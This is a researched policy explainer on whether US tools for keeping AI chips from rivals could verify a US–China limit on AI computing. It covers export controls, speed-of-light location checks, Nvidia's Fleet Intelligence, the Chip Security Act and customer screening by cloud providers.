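# Could the tools that keep AI chips from rivals verify an agreement with them?

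## What are chip denial tools, and what would an agreement on AI computing have to verify?

Chip denial tools are the checks that the United States uses to keep advanced AI chips, and remote use of those chips, away from China and other countries under its export controls. They include location checks, screening of customers who rent chips over the internet, and visits to confirm that exported chips are where their buyers promised to keep them. The US government and Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, developed the checks to hold back a rival. Over the same years, a small group of researchers has been studying how the United States and China could verify a limit on AI computing that both had accepted. Both efforts require knowing where the chips are and who is using them for what, so the denial tools might conceivably help verify such a limit.

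### Chips and FLOP

An advanced AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. Training is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while the trained model can run on only a few. Most proposals for limits therefore aim at training, since that many chips, unlike a few, need a large building and a great deal of electricity.

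Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. FLOP measures the total work in a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or cluster does it. Nvidia's H100, a chip often used for comparison, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision often used in training. The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Ten thousand H100s running at full speed would need about twelve days to do that much work. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

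Computing appeals to regulators because they can detect it, restrict access to it and measure it, none of which is easy with algorithms or data. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU relies on companies to report their own figures, and that neither it, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical means of checking them. An international limit would need independent measurement, which no government yet performs at home.

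Making these chips depends on very few firms. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that turns them into AI processors, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory. A government with influence over those companies can do a lot to decide who gets chips.

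### Export controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Between those two announcements, the Commerce Department started requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China, and Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). New rules in January 2026 made it possible for Nvidia to sell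 its stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, though Newsday noted that the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off the list. The US government was to take a 25% fee, as Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reported. In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules on remote access. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that amount at about 750 H100s.

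Export controls alone do not keep a chip in place after it ships. Moving a legally exported chip to a place or user not allowed to have it is called diversion. In the largest alleged case, the Singapore company Megaspeed helped move about $12 billion of Nvidia processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China*. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Ansari observed in April 2026 that the controls depend on being able to confirm end use after a sale, spot diversion through third countries and stop restricted customers from renting equivalent computing, but do not themselves provide any of these abilities.

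Denial tools are meant to show where chips are, who uses them and for what. Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its signed replies to servers at known places. Customer screening, known in the industry as know-your-customer or KYC, is a cloud provider's check on who rents its chips and for what. An end-use check is an official's visit or enquiry to confirm that the declared user has an exported item and is using it as declared. Companies now do some of this themselves. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that cloud firms outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its system for confirming the identity and location of GPUs, and that it would continue its own post-shipment inspections, according to Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026).

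### Denial and mutual verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. Mutual verification therefore differs from denial even when both use the same equipment.

Chip denial tools are used to monitor only one side. Nvidia's new requirement applies to cloud firms outside the United States, and the November rule counts computing that goes to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Nobody collects the location of chips in the United States for China. Under an agreement, American data centres would be as open to checking as Chinese ones, since each government would suspect the other of hiding chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes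 this mutual suspicion and proposes an agreement designed around it, in which the United States and China could each run its own independent verification.

The data from denial tools also stay on one side, though it is somewhat unclear where. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes Fleet Intelligence as a lightweight program on the customer's server that sends readings to a cloud platform run by Nvidia. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that customers do not by default have to share locations with Nvidia or the US government, and that a spokesman had said regulators wanting the data would go to the users. In both accounts, China receives none of the data. An agreement would have to give each government convincing evidence about the other's chips without exposing models, code or training data. Baker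 and colleagues list this confidentiality among the basic requirements and suggest, among other things, monitoring devices that both sides have vetted.

The American rules don't require China's consent. According to BIS (2026), the US Treasury and the White House's National Security Council ordered and drafted the November rule. Cloud firms have a limited choice. Before the wider requirement, Nvidia was already requiring firms to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official partners in Southeast Asia, a status that brings preferential access to its chips. An agreement, by contrast, would be negotiated, and the checking would be one of its terms.

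Denial and an agreement would also differ in what happens when a check finds a possible violation. Under denial, the accusing government also decides the penalty, usually the loss of chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary to its export-control list, according to *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화* (박, 2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. Scher and colleagues would put an executive council in charge of the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, so an accused country could be on the council. Their proposed responses start with diplomacy and sanctions and can go as far as disrupting a violator's AI work. Baker and colleagues are wary of any device that can both inspect chips and switch them off, and suggest that several parties should have to approve each use of the off switch.

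Denial and verification overlap somewhat. The plan from Scher and colleagues keeps export controls on states that stay outside the agreement, so denial would continue, with China among the countries imposing it.

### What an agreement might limit

The most familiar idea is a cap on a single training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, only four of which give a number. Those four are by Scher and colleagues, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

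| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁸ |

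The strictest ban starts at a threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest, and the choice of threshold greatly affects verification. A ban starting at 10²⁴ FLOP would already cover models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. At the limit of sixteen H100s, a cluster running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only a week to reach 10²².

A run cap is hard to verify because inspectors have to know what a set of chips did over weeks or months. They also have to add up work across sites, because a cheat could split one run among several data centres. The cap becomes less effective over time as better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of a threefold reduction each year, and Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research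 on better algorithms as well, which is probably the most contentious part of their plan.

A government could instead accept a cap on its total stock of chips, or on the size and number of its data centres. Wasil and colleagues include such caps among the likely terms of an agreement. Verifying them would be closer to counting missiles. Inspectors would need to know how many chips a country has and how powerful they are, with an agreed exchange rate between Nvidia's and Huawei's. They would not need to know what any chip was computing, so trade secrets would be at less risk. However, a party within its cap could still use all its chips for one very large training run, and a party could evade the cap by hiding chips in a secret warehouse.

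A halt is the most drastic option. Scher and colleagues would stop large training runs but let people keep using existing models. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Under their plan, inspectors would have to tell training apart from ordinary use on the same chips. It would be simpler to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, which Barnett, also at MIRI, keeps as a last resort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, warns that a full shutdown could do a lot of damage, because AI systems may by then be earning a lot of money or supporting critical services.

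### The three verification tasks

Whichever limit the parties choose, they have to make sure that known chips do only what the agreement allows, that new chips enter the monitored stock, and that no one is keeping a large hidden reserve. Koopmanschap and Barten organise their analysis around these three tasks. If the agreement only capped total chips, the first task would matter little, but the other two would matter even more.

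The methods proposed for known chips are fairly concrete. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart paper describes data centres keeping logs of their work, inspectors re-running a sample of it on hardware that both sides trust, and outside measurements of power draw and network traffic to distinguish training from other uses. Much of this is untested against a government determined to cheat, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until there is substantial further research. As a crude fallback, the power to chips in a known building can always be cut.

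New chips look easier to track because of the bottlenecks described above. Inspectors would follow each chip from TSMC or another fabricator through packaging until it is installed in a monitored site. If that failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. Barnett judges this much easier than finding chips already sold.

The hardest thing to verify is that no computing capacity is hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, but that something like a million chips could stay unaccounted for. Far fewer chips have a known location, as Epoch's survey of large data centres had located only 15% of the total. Satellite images help with big sites, since 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts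 and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to spot because 1,000 H100s need only the sort of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit in a twelve-metre container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may well be able to spot smaller sites.

Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world's stock. If so, smuggling matters to an agreement as well as to export controls. Barnett notes that smuggled chips often leave no formal records. Inspectors would therefore struggle to find chips that evade American controls today. Investigators who trace smuggled shipments are doing work that a future agreement would need, whatever their motive.

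That overlap raises two questions. The technical question is whether location verification, customer screening and end-use checks can do enough of these three tasks at the scale and level of confidence that a compute limit would require. The other is whether a rival would accept tools first built against it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, and concede that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may become obstacles before any technical limit does. A rival has at least one possible incentive to accept the tools. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how exported chips are used could replace sweeping national bans, which would leave American firms with more revenue and Chinese customers with more chips. It is much less certain whether Beijing would accept that exchange, or whether Washington would accept the same checks on its own data centres.

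## How does chip location verification work, and what can it prove?

No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly to a server at a known place must be close to it. Most proposals for location verification rely on this fact. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares this method with the alternatives and favours it.

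A chip with a GPS receiver would work out its own position from satellite signals and report it. GPS can be accurate to about three metres, but the signals are easy to fake. One research team faked them for about $200. Another, at the University of Texas, used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. GPS reception is also poor inside data centres, where these chips are. A chip's internet address or nearby phone masts would give a rough location too, but one researcher fooled that kind of check for less than $120.

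### Timing the reply

The machine at the known place is a landmark server. A check has three steps:

1. The server generates a random number that nobody has seen before, sends it to the chip and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer fixed in it, and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops its clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record of that chip.

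The signature is a form of attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or state. The number has to be new each time, or the owner could replay an old signature from a computer next to the server. The key has to be secret, or another computer could sign in the chip's place. An owner could still put a machine in Singapore that forwards the number to a chip in Shenzhen and passes the signature back, but this wouldn't make the chip seem closer, because the time the server measures includes the trip to Shenzhen and back.

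The signal has to go there and back, which gives a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

IAPS's formula uses the one-way time, so it doesn't divide by two. The round-trip time is simpler to measure because it requires only the server's clock.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. Suppose a company bought chips for a data centre in Singapore, and BIS suspects they are really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. If a chip answers a Singapore server in 8 milliseconds over fibre, it is at most 200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 km away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Even if the owner has a faster link, such as radio, the limit at vacuum speed is 1,200 km, so the chip can't be in Shenzhen. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the limit is 4,000 km by fibre and 6,000 km in a vacuum. Shenzhen is within both limits,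 so BIS can't tell which city the chip is in.

| Round trip to a Singapore server | Farthest possible, by fibre | Farthest possible, in a vacuum | Does it rule out Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the owner has nothing faster than fibre |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | No |

Whether a 20-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen depends on the signal speed the server's operator assumes. The safest assumption is the speed of light in a vacuum, since no signal can travel faster. But a chip would then have to reply within about 17 milliseconds to rule out Shenzhen, compared with 26 at fibre speed, and some chips outside Shenzhen would reply too slowly. After trying the method on real network timings, IAPS guessed that such failures might happen in more than half of cases. More landmark servers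 would help, since chips can reply faster to a nearby server.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

An owner can always delay a chip's reply, for instance by holding the message or sending it by a longer route, but nobody can make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, while a slow one could mean that the chip is distant, the network is busy or the owner is stalling.

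This suits export controls reasonably well, because the owner has to show that the chip is somewhere it is allowed to be. Someone with a smuggled chip in Shenzhen can make it appear that the chip could be almost anywhere, but not that it is definitely in Singapore. IAPS describes the method as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about where their chips are, not a way for outsiders to track chips without the owners' cooperation.

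Timing checks can show that a particular chip is near a given place, but they can't show that a place has no chips. A fast reply from Singapore shows that the chip that sent it isn't in Shenzhen, but other chips could be there. Under an agreement, Chinese inspectors could confirm that 10,000 declared American chips were close to their declared site in Virginia, but they would learn nothing about another 10,000 that the United States had not declared. American inspectors looking at China would face the same limit. Timing checks are therefore almost no help in detecting hidden capacity.

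However, the calculation is the same whoever owns the server. China could run landmark servers in or near the United States and time the replies of American chips without trusting an American clock. It would still have to trust the record of which keys belong to real chips, which Nvidia keeps for its own chips.

### How accurate is it?

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York passed through St Petersburg, Stockholm and Munich, then went back to Stockholm and on through Helsinki before crossing the Atlantic. It travelled about 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. If the reply took the same route, the round trip would take at least 110 milliseconds, compared with 75 over a straight fibre. That delay would show only that the chip was within 11,050 km of the server.

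Using several servers narrows down the chip's location, because each fast reply confines the chip to a circle around one server and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Engineers can also estimate the chip's most likely position by measuring how long messages usually take in a region. IAPS reports that recent methods of this type have a median error below 10 km with good server coverage, and that errors across all methods range from roughly 10 to 1,000 km.

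Estimates based on usual delays are less secure than the simple speed-of-light limit, because an owner with a private fibre line, free of other traffic, can answer faster than usual and make the chip appear closer than it is. Most academic work on locating machines this way aimed to check where cloud companies stored data, and IAPS notes that it mostly ignores determined cheating. So the methods with the best accuracy figures are probably not the most secure.

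Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is less optimistic, putting accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites a Tech Times report. Light in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a tiny network delay adds miles to the estimate. At that accuracy, inspectors can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart.

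A rough location is often good enough for export controls. BIS mainly wants to know which country a chip is in, and Singapore is far enough from China for a rough location to tell them apart. Places near borders can be harder. The Polish port of Gdansk, for example, is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A compute limit would require more precision, because inspectors checking a cap on the size of a data centre would need to know which building the chips are in, and northern Virginia has many data centres within 20 miles of each other. IAPS hoped that regulators could use location data to notice large clusters of chips that might be training a model, but judged this impractical if the error exceeds several kilometres.

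A chip's location also doesn't show how it is being used. A chip could be in Malaysia, where it should be, while a customer in Beijing rents it over the internet.

### Keys, silence and older chips

The method works only if the key stays inside the chip. Anyone who extracted it could have an ordinary computer in Singapore sign replies while the chip worked somewhere else. IAPS recommends combining timing checks with a central registry that lists every chip, its buyer and its declared location. It thinks this would make large-scale faking too hard and expensive for most cheats other than governments.

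An agreement, however, has to guard against cheating by governments. IAPS sorts potential cheaters into three groups by how much they would spend and how much they fear getting caught. American technology companies are in the mildest group, and shell companies and firms with close ties to hostile governments are in the middle. The last group has large resources and does not mind being caught. IAPS puts treaty verification there, along with the hardest export-control cases. It calls for "provably secure" software or hardware against this group and does not claim that existing chips meet that standard. This placement may be slightly too pessimistic about treaties, since a government that has signed an agreement and benefits from it would usually mind being caught cheating. Such a government might belong in the middle group until it decided to leave the agreement.

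A chip can train models without an internet connection, in which case the landmark server gets no response from it. With a registry, regulators know which chips have stopped responding, but not whether they were smuggled, broke or are sitting in a warehouse. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a later study, acknowledges that timing checks reveal little during shipping and storage, before the chip is switched on. But smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a 2025 explainer. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that a shell company in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. Investigators would know that the chips never checked in from Malaysia, but not where they went.

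The later IAPS study therefore suggests using timing checks first, followed by video or on-site inspections if something looks wrong. Video inspections cost less than visits but are easier to fake, possibly with AI-generated footage.

Older chips may lack usable attestation, and without it the server cannot identify which chip is replying. Chips from other manufacturers would need their own keys and records. This matters a good deal for an agreement with China, where Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece against new chip controls. None of the American programmes covers those chips.

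Cost is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer later reported an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates probably assume different coverage. *The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper that supports compulsory checks, describes a system with "a dozen or more" servers, and twelve at that price would cost $300,000 a year. All these sums are small compared with the $12 billion of processors that Megaspeed allegedly helped move to China, but they leave out the cost of staff to follow up suspicious results and any sales that American firms might lose because buyers dislike the checks.

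### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now has a working system, Fleet Intelligence, that does part of this. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026, promoting it at that point as a convenience. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes a service for monitoring the health of large groups of GPUs and checking that nobody has tampered with them.

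An open-source program sends readings from a customer's servers to Nvidia's cloud and changes nothing on the chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The system combines these readings with communication delays to judge whether a chip is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will establish location during an official audit, so outsiders can't yet tell how close the system comes to the signed and timed exchange that IAPS recommends.

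Fleet Intelligence runs on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it supports attestation only on the two newer generations. This looks like a product choice rather than a hardware limit, because Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s. For now, Fleet Intelligence's only evidence about an H100 is unsigned readings from the customer's own server, which are weak evidence if the customer is the suspect.

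Nvidia's requirement of 30 November 2026 applies to "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign companies whose business is renting out GPUs. Nvidia said that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that customers can use it to back up their declarations when BIS audits them. It announced the requirement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate about the company's compliance with export controls.

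Voltgrid News points out that nobody outside the company has checked the 100,000 figure. If it is right, the tool covers about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The figure is also roughly the top of Barnett's estimated range for the number of GPUs in a single frontier training run. The new requirement should raise the total, but Nvidia has not said when it starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

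An early reaction from the trade suggests that buyers will accept checks if that gets them chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new American rules would slow down honest customers, but said that if promising to install the tool helped win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". This is only one company, and it has no dispute with the American government. A Chinese buyer would have much more reason to hesitate.

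### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia's requirement is a company policy, which it could drop. Congress has been working on a law to make such checks compulsory since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others from both parties introduced a House version. The bill would have given chipmakers 180 days after enactment to equip exported chips with "chip security mechanisms". Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

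In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and to review their technical feasibility first. Townhall also quotes the association as calling the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The doubt about feasibility now looks weak. Nvidia privately told Foster that the tracking requirement was technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report from November 2026, and a few weeks later it imposed a version of tracking itself. "Untested" is fairer, since nobody has published a trial of any of these systems against a well-funded opponent.

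The commercial objection, that tracked chips could drive customers to Huawei, is harder to dismiss. A Townhall writer who voted in Congress for strict controls on satellite exports in 1998 recalls that foreign manufacturers responded by developing and advertising satellites without American parts. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look as if Washington controlled it. Chinese officials had already begun to question the security of Nvidia's chips. For an agreement, this objection matters more than feasibility, because a mechanism is no use for mutual verification if the other side has stopped buying the chips that contain it.

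The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, with the deadline extended to a year. In June, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would direct the Commerce Secretary to require that any covered AI chip sent to a foreign country have a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". The Secretary would have 210 days to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final.

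The Chip Security Act defines a location verification mechanism broadly. Options include timing checks with landmark servers, periodic on-site audits, and letting an American-headquartered company vouch for chips that stay under its own continuous control. The last would presumably suit American cloud companies with data centres abroad. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the Commerce Department decides which option applies, so the law could take effect without any timing checks. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, which would give a cheat time to move chips in or out. That is a fair point, and arms inspectors have long had to deal with the same problem.

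Other provisions bear on whether the system could ever be mutual:

- The Secretary could keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. This would be close to the registry that IAPS recommends, but in the hands of one government.
- The final rule could oblige companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is in a permitted place. That would at least deal with chips that go silent.
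- None of the requirements would apply to chips inside the United States.
- The Secretary could waive the requirements if untracked foreign chips became plentiful enough to put American ones at a serious disadvantage.

The amendment also provides that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely), geofencing (limits on what a chip can do outside a set area), or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, claims based on similar wording that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. A Chinese lawyer would notice that the wording is weaker than that. The Act does not oblige the Secretary to demand a kill switch, and another clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers untouched.

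Until December 2026 it was unclear whether the Chip Security Act would survive the negotiations over the defence package. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully campaigned to remove a different chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, at the same stage. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The final package was to include the Chip Security Act with minimal changes, alongside the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, two further measures against Chinese access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Both houses still had to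 pass the package. If it becomes law in December and the one-year deadline survives, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to finalise the rules.

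## What does cloud customer screening reveal about how chips are used?

A company that rents time on a chip uses it over the internet, so checking the chip's location reveals nothing about the company. But the cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, and customer screening gives regulators access to some of that information.

### Why renting escaped the ban

American export law covers shipments of goods, software and technology, and a provider that rents out computing ships none of these to its customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to take this view, advising companies that the "service of providing computational capacity" fell outside its rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese firm that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Singapore.

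Many Chinese customers apparently did rent chips abroad. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened. It attributes this mainly to data centres serving Chinese customers remotely, with smuggling as a suspected lesser cause. In October 2023 BIS had banned exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, without specifying whether this covered rentals. BIS now maintains that it did, and that such rentals have therefore been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the earlier advice.

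Customers who rent chips can lose access to them, because the provider can close their accounts. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, rates this kind of enforcement "highly feasible" and notes that providers already use it widely. The US government might have preferred Chinese firms to rent chips rather than own them, provided that somebody was monitoring the customers.

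### How screening works

Banks have long had to establish who their customers are and to question suspicious transactions. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim recommended that the US government require something similar of cloud firms, an idea that Microsoft had already proposed. A full screening process would have five steps:

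1. **Identity.** The provider confirms that the customer is the person or company it claims to be.
2. **Beneficial owner.** The provider finds out who ultimately owns or controls the customer, since a company registered in Singapore may belong to a parent in Beijing.
3. **Stated purpose.** The customer declares what it wants the chips for, such as training a model or running an existing one.
4. **Running total.** The provider adds up the customer's chip-hours. One chip rented for one hour is one chip-hour.
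5. **Report.** When the total passes a set threshold, the provider tells the government or makes the customer prove that it has done so.

*Governing Through the Cloud* says identity checks are probably feasible if providers do them rigorously and concentrate on customers who rent a lot of computing. A customer's stated purpose is weak evidence until the provider compares it with later usage. For example, a customer might say it is training several small models, each below the reporting threshold. If its usage looks like one large run, the provider can ask for an explanation or refer the case to regulators.

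The running total bears most directly on a compute limit. An H100 running at full speed for an hour does about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which gives a ceiling on what any customer has done:

FLOP used ≤ H100 chip-hours × 3.6 × 10¹⁸

A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days gets 1.44 million chip-hours, or at most 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The customer can't have broken a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on those chips. It may have broken a cap of 10²⁴, but it may also have trained several smaller models or left the chips idle half the time, and the provider can't tell which from the bill alone. According to Ansari, Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches set fractions of a threshold. With a cap of 10²⁴ and a warning at half of it, this customer would trigger the warning in under three days.

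### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Cloud firms already record which chips a customer uses, how many and for how long, how the chips are networked, how much power they draw and the traffic between them. They need these records for billing, maintenance and catching fraud, and can collect them without opening a customer's files. Training a large model typically keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks, whereas the load from answering users' questions rises and falls with demand. Power readings alone can't always distinguish training from other work. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, according to Ansari, or a steady 150 kW, but a climate simulation can also draw steady power for days. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training.

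Software that combines several of these signals should do better. Ansari, citing *Governing Through the Cloud*, reports that classifiers trained on data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the labelled data, supports a narrower claim. The researchers ran 3,430 jobs on the cluster, recorded seven readings from each GPU, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and trained classifiers on one-minute samples. The best classifier was right 93% of the time on samples from the middle of a job, but accuracy was lower on the first minute, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data similarly.

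All of those jobs were AI training. The classifier had to identify which of 26 neural networks was running, and it never had to separate AI from climate models or other scientific work. The 95% figure probably comes from later work on the same data, since Tang and colleagues published their results as a baseline for others to beat. Telling 26 networks apart is arguably harder than telling training from everything else, so the result is encouraging. But the networks were small by current standards, and the cluster had only 448 GPUs, compared with 10,000 or more chips in a frontier training run.

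Nobody in the study tried to fool the classifier. Ansari confirms that researchers have not systematically tested classification against customers who disguise their work, and rates it as ready to use now only where customers cooperate. A customer could add pointless calculations to change the power profile, or pause a run at intervals so that it looks like several short ones. Disguise would take extra computing time, but nobody has measured how much. Until someone does, the 95% figure is weak evidence of how well the method would catch a government that was cheating on an agreement.

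### The American rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from developers of very large models and from operators of clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The order left identity checks on cloud customers to the Commerce Department, which in January 2024 proposed requiring American cloud firms to verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule apparently never became final, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari treats the order as a working precedent for customer screening, which seems generous if the checks never took effect.

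The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend the main export-control law to cover access to chips through the cloud. BIS lobbied for the bill, apparently because the agency thought it lacked the power to act otherwise. The bill had some support in both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale, and it will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it.

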